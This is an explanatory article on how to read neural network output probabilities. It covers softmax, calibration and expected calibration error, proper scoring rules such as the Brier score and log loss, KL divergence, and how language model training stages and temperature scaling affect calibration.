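# Proper scoring rules, reward training and what a neural network's output probabilities mean

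## What does it mean to read a network's output as a probability?

A neural network that chooses among options, such as the labels of an image or the next word of a sentence, usually outputs one positive number per option, and these numbers add up to one. Engineers commonly call them probabilities, but whether they are probabilities of anything outside the network depends on how developers trained it. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true distribution, so training on one pushes the numbers towards the frequencies of real outcomes. Training on reward raises the numbers for whichever outputs earn the most reward. Most language models now go through both kinds of training, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

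Suppose someone asks two models whether it will rain tomorrow, and both output 0.7 for A (rain) and 0.3 for B (no rain). Developers trained the first model on years of weather records to predict the outcome. If it learned the task well, it rains on about 70% of the days that get this output, and a farmer can plan on that. Developers trained the second model by having it answer A or B and giving it a point for each correct answer. Its 0.7 is the chance that it will answer A. Answering A more often earns more points on average whether the chance of rain is 90% or 55%, so training raises the output for A in both cases, and a 0.7 partway through training is compatible with either. The farmer can infer from it at most that rain seemed more likely than not.

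### Logits and softmax

The last layer first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If three options have logits a, b and c, the output for the first is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)). With logits of 1, 0 and −1, the calculation is as follows.

| Option | Logit | Exponential | Output |
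|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 |
| B | 0 | 1.000 | 0.245 |
| C | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 4.086 | 1.000 |

The outputs are positive because the exponential of any real number is positive, and they sum to one because each exponential is divided by the sum of them all. Neither property depends on training data, so even an untrained network with random weights produces outputs that are positive and sum to one.

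The outputs depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three leaves the outputs unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Rescaling the logits does change the outputs, and users of language models do this through a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. For the same network and the same question, the output for A rises from 0.665 to 0.867 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.506 at a temperature of 2.

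The name softmax comes from Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990). Bridle wanted a classifier to output the probability of each class given the input, and proposed the formula because probabilities must be positive and sum to one. Bridle relied on the training criterion to make the values accurate. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, separated these two requirements further. They pointed out that anyone can shift and normalise a network's outputs to fit the axioms of probability. They ran a separate "calibration" set of images through a trained digit-recognition network, recorded where the outputs for each digit fell, and estimated the class probabilities from those records.

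### Four things that 0.7 can mean

An output of 0.7 for A can stand for any of four quantities. As an event frequency, it means A turns out true in 70% of cases with the same evidence. As a text frequency, it means 70% of the documents containing this passage continue with A. As an output frequency, it means the model produces A in 70% of many runs on the same input. As a credence, the philosopher's term for a degree of belief, it means the model is 70% confident that A is true.

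An outcome's frequency in text differs from its frequency in the world when people write about some outcomes more than others. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a coin weighted towards heads. The correct output for this coin depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to reproduce text can overstate the coin's bias, because heads also appears more often than tails in writing about coin tosses. A forecaster would output the coin's actual chance of heads. A model that gets credit only for correct guesses does best with an output of 1, since heads is always the better guess.

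The output frequency reading holds by construction if the software samples from the full distribution at the temperature used to compute the outputs. If it always picks the highest output instead, a model with 0.7 for A produces A every time. Bridle already described this reading, in which a class is drawn at random with the outputs as weights, rather than chosen for having the largest output. A rule that gives each available action, such as each next token, a probability is called a policy.

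Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, writes the forecast and the policy as separate objects: p(s|o) is the probability of a state of the world s given an observation o, and π(a|o) is the probability of an action a given the same observation. Both are positive and sum to one, but their values can differ widely. In an example from Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9. Carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1, so at a forecast of 0.3 the best policy puts probability 1 on the umbrella. The different words "umbrella" and "rain" make it clear that this 1 is not a forecast. But when a model answers questions, the action "answer A" and the state "A is true" share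 a label, so it is easy to mistake the probability of the action for a forecast.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to flip a coin, five times in plain wording and five times with the word "fair" added. Both models answered heads all ten times, with an average output probability of at least 0.998 for that token. This number was close to how often the models answered heads, but it was almost 0.5 higher than the chance that a fair coin lands heads.

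Credence is the hardest of the four to check. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, list three ways researchers try to measure it: asking the model to state its confidence, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the output for a token such as "True". They doubt all three. A stated confidence is itself one random sample from the model's outputs. The counts depend on the temperature and the sampling method, which the user chooses. Sampling from the full distribution at the training temperature would remove that distortion, but Keeling and Street see no positive explanation of why the counts would then track a belief. Token outputs apply to strings of characters, whereas a credence applies to a proposition, which many strings can express.

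Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates the difference between strings and propositions with a clinical example. A model may assign 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under a rewording with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case stays at 0.60. That total is the probability that the model will call the case urgent, which can differ from the probability that it is urgent. In Dixon's example, a correction fitted on other cases converts the 0.60 to a probability of 0.51 that the patient's state is urgent. Dixon also ran simulations in which the correct distribution was known exactly. The entropy of the raw phrase outputs, a measure of how spread out they are, had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct distribution.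 After the correction, the correlation was 0.742.

Some researchers therefore look for belief in a pattern across many responses or inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, work from behaviour alone. In each of three domains, they gave a model 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, then fitted one hidden number per case to the responses. For highly capable models, this number correctly ranked held-out responses in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The stronger models also came closer to following a threshold rule, which means taking an action when the hidden number is above some level and declining it when the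 number is below. Under such a rule, a model with a belief of 0.7 would take the action almost always or almost never, so a model's output probabilities for actions need not match its beliefs, even if it has them.

### Calibration

Frequencies, unlike credences, can be checked directly against data. A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so 70% of the cases it gives 70% turn out true. More exactly, for every value v that the predictor outputs, the outcomes in the cases with that output, coded as 1 if true and 0 if false, must average v. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single forecast of 0.7 cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Calibration is useful for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella. Someone who knows only a calibrated forecast does best to treat it as the true chance of rain, and their average loss will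 be exactly what the forecast implies.

The following table sorts 200 invented forecasts into four groups, or bins, of similar probability.

| Average forecast | Cases | Came true | Frequency | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

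The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Here it is 0.030 + 0.015 + 0.030 = 0.075. For networks with more than two options, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same formula to the highest output, called the confidence, and compares it with how often the top option is correct. The paper also uses reliability diagrams, which plot the frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The last bin in the table, with an average forecast of 0.90 and a frequency of 0.75, would fall below the diagonal, a sign of overconfidence. A reliability diagram does not show how many cases each point represents. This matters when reading well-known examples such as OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 before and after reward training.

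*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) cautions that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin when the ECE is measured. Suppose a bin holds 40 forecasts, of which 20 forecasts of 0.65 come true 15 times and 20 forecasts of 0.75 come true 13 times. The average forecast and the frequency are both 0.70, so the measured gap is zero even though each group is off by 0.10. The exact ECE, which uses no bins, has a different problem, discussed by Gopalan and Hu: tiny changes in the forecasts can change it greatly. If half of all days are rainy, a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If the forecast changes to 0.501 on the days that turn out rainy and 0.499 on the others, the ECE rises to 0.499, because it now rains every time the forecast is 0.501 and never when it is 0.499.

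A low ECE also doesn't make forecasts informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one day from another. Simeone, like Gopalan and Hu, compares this forecaster with one who states the true probability for each day, and calibration alone cannot distinguish the two. Answers can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Someone who answers every question correctly but always reports a confidence of 0.6 has an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of 0.4.

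An analyst must first decide which outcome the outputs are supposed to match. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that on a multiple-choice question, the outputs for the tokens A, B, C and D already form a prediction of the answer. For open questions, they sample many responses, group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Whether a model is calibrated can depend on the outcome chosen. Its outputs may be calibrated for the next word of web pages but badly calibrated for facts about the world those pages describe. They are always calibrated for the model's own samples, whatever it learned.

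### How developers train language models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. At each position the network outputs a distribution over its whole vocabulary, and the training software computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the output for the token that came next. An output of 0.665 for that token gives a loss of 0.41, and an output of 0.090 gives a loss of 2.41. The software then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Bridle derived the slope of the loss for each logit, which is the output minus 1 for the correct option and the output itself for every other option. If B comes next in the three-option example, the slopes are 0.665 for A, −0.755 for B and 0.090 for C, so training pushes B's logit up and the other two down.

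Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on different text with the same log loss. Developers collect prompts with example responses written by people or other models, and train the model to predict the response tokens. Wagner and Abend observe that these responses need not follow the distribution of the pretraining text, since developers select them for being helpful. After SFT, text frequency therefore means frequency in a different and much narrower body of text.

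In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model trains on its own responses. It generates several responses to a prompt, and people judge which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of the reference model, the language model as it was when this stage began.

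Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. It suits tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model typically makes several attempts at each problem, and the checker gives 1 to a correct result and 0 to an incorrect one. In one common scheme, the algorithm subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375, so each success gets +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt and lowers the probability of every token in a failed one. When the checker grades only the final answer, the reasoning steps before it get the same score as the answer.

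Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without generating new responses during training. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For each response, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model and its probability under the reference model. It subtracts the rejected response's value from the preferred one's, multiplies the difference by a constant, and applies the logistic function, which is softmax for two options. The loss is minus the logarithm of the result. DPO therefore uses a log loss, but the loss scores the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. The model's token probabilities are used only to compute that preference probability.

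## Which scoring rules make the true probability the best report?

Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO all minimise a log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which is based on squared error, is also proper. Some other formulas look just as sensible but favour exaggerated forecasts, and training on them pushes a network's outputs away from the true frequencies.

### Definitions

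A scoring rule takes a reported distribution q and the outcome y that happened, and returns a number S(q, y). From this section on, that number is a loss, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) also minimise the score in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat it as a reward and maximise it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Changing the sign converts between the two conventions.

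If the outcomes follow the distribution p, the expected loss from reporting q is

L(q, p) = Σ p(y) S(q, y),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. The rule is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for every p and q, so that no report beats the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so that nothing ties with the truth either. A rule that charges every forecaster the same amount is proper, as Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, points out, but it gives no incentive to be accurate. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, leaves the best report unchanged.

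The mathematics of proper scoring rules is the same for human forecasters and neural networks, but p means something different in each case. When someone pays a human forecaster by a proper scoring rule, p is the forecaster's own belief, and reporting it honestly is the best strategy if the forecaster cares only about the expected score. When developers train a network on past cases, p is the frequency of each outcome in the process that produced those cases, so we don't need to assume that the network believes anything.

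A network's report also depends on an input, such as today's humidity. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the function from inputs to distributions with the lowest average loss is the one that gives the true distribution of outcomes for each input, apart from inputs that have zero probability of occurring. A network that receives only humidity would therefore minimize its average loss by outputting the frequency of rain at each humidity.

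### Origins in weather forecasting

In 1905 W. E. Cooke, a forecaster in Western Australia, began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts, which raised the problem of how to grade them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than analysing the weather. Brier proposed adding up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, then averaging over the forecasts. Ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

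Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits I. J. Good with proving, in 1952, that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy characterised all proper rules. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) described the starting point as finding a way to pay a weatherman that would motivate him to reveal his actual probabilities. The 1956 paper gave no proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised its result using convex analysis. The same year, Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) gave the general treatment that most later work cites, which covers outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities.

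### The Brier score and the log loss with two outcomes

Let p be the true chance of rain and q the reported chance. The Brier score for one forecast is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Brier's original version also counts the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every value and gives a range of 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, notes that the factor of two is a matter of tradition. The expected loss is

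p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log loss is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it stays dry. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which has slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q)) with respect to q. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the only minimum is at q = p.

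Bridle's slope for the rain logit is q − 1 on a rainy day and q on a dry one, so its average is p(q − 1) + (1 − p)q = q − p. Each rainy day in the training data pushes the output q up and each dry day pushes it down, and these effects cancel when q equals p, the frequency of rain.

The table gives the expected losses for a true chance of 0.7.

| Reported chance | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
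|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Even the true report has a loss of 0.21, because knowing only that the chance is 0.7 doesn't tell a forecaster which days will be dry. A loss of that size therefore doesn't show that a forecast is bad.

The Brier score and the log loss agree on the best report but can rank other reports differently. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss because they are equally far from 0.7, but 0.9 has a clearly worse expected log loss. A report of 0.88 does better than 0.5 on the Brier score (0.242 against 0.250) but worse on the log loss (0.726 against 0.693). Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such reversals persist even with infinite data, so an analyst comparing two imperfect models has to choose the rule with the application in mind.

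### Rules that reward exaggeration

Suppose a client pays the forecaster the probability placed on what happened, which is q if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't. With a true chance of 0.7, the expected payment is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The average payment rises steadily with q. An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.70. As losses (1 minus the payment), these are 0.42 and 0.30. The best report is 1 whenever the true chance is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. Statisticians call this rule the linear score. Its payment equals the expected reward of a model that answers "rain" with probability q and gets a point for being right.

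Gneiting and Raftery warn against the linear score "despite its intuitive appeal". In their example, a quantity follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecaster who spreads all the probability evenly between −0.8 and 0.8 gets a better expected linear score than one who reports the true distribution. The evenly spread forecast gives zero probability to values outside that interval, which occur about 42% of the time.

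Another improper rule came from an attempt to improve on squared error. It adds the forecaster's reported variance to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean. Lindgren shows that the expected loss is the true variance, plus the squared error of the forecast mean, plus the reported variance. The forecaster can always lower the last term by reporting a smaller variance, so the best report has the correct mean and a variance of zero. Dividing the squared distance by the reported variance, and adding the logarithm of that variance rather than the variance itself, removes this incentive.

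### The curve behind each proper rule

For each proper rule, the curve H(p) = L(p, p) gives the lowest expected loss achievable when the true chance is p. For the Brier score the curve is p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. For the log loss it is the Shannon entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which peaks at 0.693. Both curves are concave, meaning they bend downwards everywhere.

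With two outcomes and a smooth curve, the expected loss of any report follows from one formula:

L(q, p) = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q),

where H′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The right-hand side describes the straight line that touches the curve at q, and the expected loss is the height of that line above p. A line that touches a concave curve never passes below it. The lowest possible height above p is therefore the curve itself, which the forecaster reaches by reporting q = p.

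The figures for the Brier score confirm this. The line touching the arch at 0.5 is horizontal, at a height of 0.25, so reporting 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the true chance. The line touching it at 1 has a height of zero there and a slope of −1, so its height at 0.7 is 0.30, as in the table.

Conversely, every proper rule comes from a concave curve. For a fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in p, because it averages two fixed losses with weights p and 1 − p. Under a proper rule, H(p) is the lowest of these lines at each p, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines is always concave. Every concave curve with finite values also yields a proper rule, which is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. Treating scores as rewards turns the curve upside down, which is why the result is usually stated for convex functions. Gneiting and Raftery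 prove it for any number of outcomes.

There are infinitely many concave curves and therefore infinitely many proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery also describe the statistician Mark Schervish's way of comparing these rules, which uses the decisions that people base on forecasts. A decision with threshold c (0.1 in the umbrella example) has a loss of c for acting unnecessarily and 1 − c for failing to act when action was needed. Under mild conditions, the loss under any proper rule is a weighted total of the losses from such decisions, over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log loss uses the weight 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. The log loss therefore suits uses in which the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance matters.

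### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from the expected loss leaves the cost of misreporting. For the Brier score with two outcomes this cost is (q − p)². For the log loss it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = L(q, p) − L(p, p) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)).

With a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.5 costs 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082, and reporting 0.9 costs 0.154.

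A short argument shows that the divergence is never negative, which proves that the log loss is strictly proper for any number of outcomes. The logarithm of a positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to x = q(y) / p(y) for every outcome that can happen gives

−D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)) ≤ Σ (q(y) − p(y)) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because, over the outcomes that can happen, p sums to one and q sums to at most one. Both inequalities are equalities only when q equals p.

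KL divergence is a kind of distance, but it is not symmetric. If the true chance is 1 and the report is 0.7, the divergence is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. If the true chance is 0.7 and the report is 1, the divergence is infinite, because the report gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen. Anyone who uses it to compare two models therefore has to say which one takes the place of p. The KL penalty in reward training applies the same formula to the trained model and the reference model.

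### Why language models use the log loss

The log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Suppose the first of three possible outcomes happens, and two forecasters had each given it a probability of 0.6. One put the remaining 0.4 on the second outcome, and the other split it evenly between the second and the third. Both have a log loss of 0.511. The Brier score, summed over all three outcomes, also depends on how they distributed the remaining 0.4, so it is 0.32 for the first forecaster and 0.24 for the second.

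With three or more outcomes, the log loss is the only smooth, strictly proper rule that is local, apart from rescaling it or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. To show this for rules that treat all outcomes alike, let the loss be f(q(y)) for some smooth function f. At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged, so p(y) f′(q(y)) must be the same for every outcome. Under a proper rule the best report is p itself, so x f′(x) must take the same value at any two probabilities that can occur in one distribution. With three or more outcomes, any two positive probabilities that sum to less than one can occur together, since the other outcomes can have the remaining probability. Two probabilities with a larger sum can each occur with the same small one, so x f′(x) must be equal at those two as well. Therefore x f′(x)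 equals a single constant, −k, and f(x) must be −k ln x plus a constant.

The argument fails with two outcomes, a case that Border's condition of at least three excludes. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. The forecast then contains no additional information for a local rule to ignore, so every rule is local, including the Brier score.

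Locality is useful when the list of outcomes is too long to write down. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason the log loss dominates language modelling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Computing the Brier score for a whole text would require summing the squared probabilities of all of them, while the log loss requires only the probability of the text that a person wrote. A language model computes this probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the log loss for the text equals the sum of the log losses for its tokens. Training on one token at a time therefore also trains the distribution over whole texts.

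The log loss is convenient for language models, but Shao and colleagues found a way to train them with other scoring rules. They applied the Brier score to each token separately, which is feasible because the network already computes an output for every token in its vocabulary. If every conditional distribution is correct, their product is the correct distribution over whole texts, so the true distribution remains the unique optimum. They also tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual token by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. Replacing the log loss with these rules substantially improved text generation, including when they fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

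Their work also shows how differently strictly proper rules can behave near the optimum. Suppose developers want a network to output 0.901 for one of 100 labels and 0.001 for each of the others, a common technique for reducing overconfidence. If the network instead outputs 1 for the main label and 0 for the rest, its expected log loss is infinite, but its expected Brier loss is only 0.0099 above the minimum and its expected spherical loss only 0.0001 above. In practice, Shao and colleagues found that networks trained with some rules failed to learn the small targets, so they added a logarithmic term to penalize these errors more heavily. Critics of the log loss object that it has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts.

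Some forecasters also object to locality. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 20 seems better than one concentrated on 5, even if both gave 21 the same low probability. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists therefore developed rules that are sensitive to distance. The most popular, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the value be at most x?" over every threshold x.

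### What other losses elicit

Many losses score a single number instead of a distribution, and the best number to report depends on the loss. Suppose a bus is on time with probability 0.4, 5 minutes late with probability 0.3 and 30 minutes late with probability 0.3. A passenger asks for one estimate of the delay.

| Loss | Best estimate | Property of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10.5 minutes | Mean |
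| Absolute error | 5 minutes | Median |
| Zero-one loss | 0 minutes | Most likely outcome |

The expected squared error of an estimate m is the variance of the delay plus the squared difference between m and the mean, so the mean is the best estimate. For absolute error, raising the estimate slightly brings it closer to every delay above it and further from every delay below it, so the expected loss is lowest at the median, where half of the probability lies on each side. Zero-one loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. Its expected value is 1 minus the probability that the estimate is exactly right, so the best estimate is the most likely outcome.

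Statisticians say that a loss elicits a property if reporting that property minimises the expected loss. Some properties have no such loss. Waghmare and Ziegel give the example of the variance, which no loss elicits alone, although some losses elicit the mean and variance together.

These results explain why the Brier score works. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the mean of the outcome is the probability of rain, so squared error elicits the probability. If the report is q, its absolute error is 1 − q when it rains and q when it doesn't, which is the linear score written as a loss. The linear score therefore elicits the median, which is 1 when the chance of rain is above one half and 0 when it is below.

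Zero-one loss can also grade a whole distribution, by checking only whether its highest probability falls on the outcome that happened. Machine learning researchers routinely use this measure under the name accuracy. If the true chance is 0.7, every report above 0.5, including both 0.7 and 0.99, has an expected loss of 0.3, the lowest possible. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Its curve H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which forms two straight lines that meet in a peak at p = 0.5.

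### Splitting the Brier score into calibration and informativeness

A strictly proper rule grades calibration and informativeness together, and for the Brier score the two parts separate exactly. Sort the forecasts into groups so that all forecasts in a group are equal. For group k, let w be its share of the cases, f the forecast and o the observed frequency, and let ō be the frequency over all cases. Then

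average Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

where the sums run over the groups. The first term is miscalibration, the squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. The second is informativeness, often called resolution or discrimination. It is large when the groups have very different frequencies, and it lowers the loss. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is.

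The formula follows from the two-outcome identity above. Within a group, the average loss is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging o(1 − o) over the groups gives the overall uncertainty ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the group frequencies around ō.

This example uses the 200 invented forecasts from the calibration table and assumes that every forecast in a group equals the group's average. The event happened in 97 of the 200 cases, a frequency of 0.485.

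| Forecast | Frequency | Share of cases | Miscalibration | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0000 | 0.0296 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0022 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.0082 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.0140 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.0083 | 0.0540 |

Uncertainty is 0.485 × 0.515 = 0.2498, so the average Brier score is 0.0083 − 0.0540 + 0.2498, or 0.204 after rounding. Someone who gave 0.485 every time would have no miscalibration but a worse score, 0.250. A model can therefore improve its Brier score while its calibration gets worse. Replacing each forecast with its group's observed frequency would remove the miscalibration and reduce the score to 0.196. Any further improvement would require telling cases apart better.

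Brier discussed both parts in 1950. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained in 7% of the cases with a forecast below 0.2 and in only 50% of those with a forecast of 0.8 or more. The forecasts were informative but overstated the chance of rain, so Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Brier added that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster can give probabilities near 0 or 1.

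Waghmare and Ziegel give the same split for all proper rules, replacing the squared differences with the rule's own penalty for misreporting. Under the log loss, miscalibration is the average KL divergence between the outcome frequencies that follow each forecast and the forecast.

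## When does training on a proper scoring rule fall short of true probabilities?

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but a network has to learn that distribution from examples. Around 1990, several research groups proved that a classifier trained on squared error or log loss does learn it under ideal conditions. Real training departs from those conditions. Some departures are easy to correct for afterwards, but under others, reporting the true probabilities can get the worst available score.

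### The classical result and its assumptions

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs that the true probabilities minimize both the expected Brier loss and the expected log loss. Their network has one output per class, and the target for each training example is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. At any input, an output's expected squared error, which is its expected Brier loss, is lowest when the output equals the true probability of that class. If the network's outputs can be set separately at each input, giving the true probabilities everywhere therefore minimizes the expected loss. The proof for the log loss has the same form. Duda and Hart had established the two-class case for squared error by 1973, and Richard and Lippmann cite seven other papers from 1989 to 1991 with their own derivations.

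Richard and Lippmann pointed out that an output far from both 0 and 1 may be correct, because the same input can come from more than one class. Many engineers had taken such outputs as a sign that the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann also trained three kinds of network on simulated problems with known probabilities. The outputs followed the true values closely and summed to about one, although the training did not require them to sum to one. They were less accurate with less data or a smaller network.

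The result relies on six assumptions:

- The targets are actual outcomes, coded as 0 and 1.
- The network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities as a function of the input.
- The training data are unlimited, so the average loss on them equals the expected loss.
- The training algorithm finds the lowest loss.
- New cases come from the same process as the training data.
- The network's outputs do not affect the outcomes.

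Developers break the first assumption when they soften the targets to reduce overconfidence. With the softened targets of 0.901 and 0.001 from the previous section, the best output for a label with true probability p is the average target, 0.001 + 0.9p. If p is 0.99, the best output is only 0.892. Most authors leave the last assumption unstated because it is so natural, but Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found it stated in McCarthy's 1956 paper.

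### Overfitting and temperature scaling

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A modern network with 110 layers classified more of the images correctly but was overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

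Their explanation starts from the third assumption. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits. Suppose a network with two options gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every training image. On new images it also gives its top option 0.9, but that option is correct only 80% of the time. Doubling the logits raises each 0.9 to 0.988. The log loss on the training images falls from 0.105 to 0.012, while the log loss on new images rises from 0.545 to 0.891.

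Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a training run on CIFAR-100. Late in the run, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting its probabilities while still learning to classify. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), but they did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

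Temperature scaling corrects much of the miscalibration after training by dividing all logits by the same positive number, the temperature. The analyst freezes the network and chooses the temperature that minimises the log loss on labelled examples the network was not trained on. In the example above, a temperature of 3.17 turns 0.988 back into 0.80 and lowers the log loss on new images to 0.500. The division leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

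| Network | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet (photographs) | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| Deep averaging network | 20 News (articles) | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Deep averaging network | Reuters (articles) | 0.85% | 0.91% |

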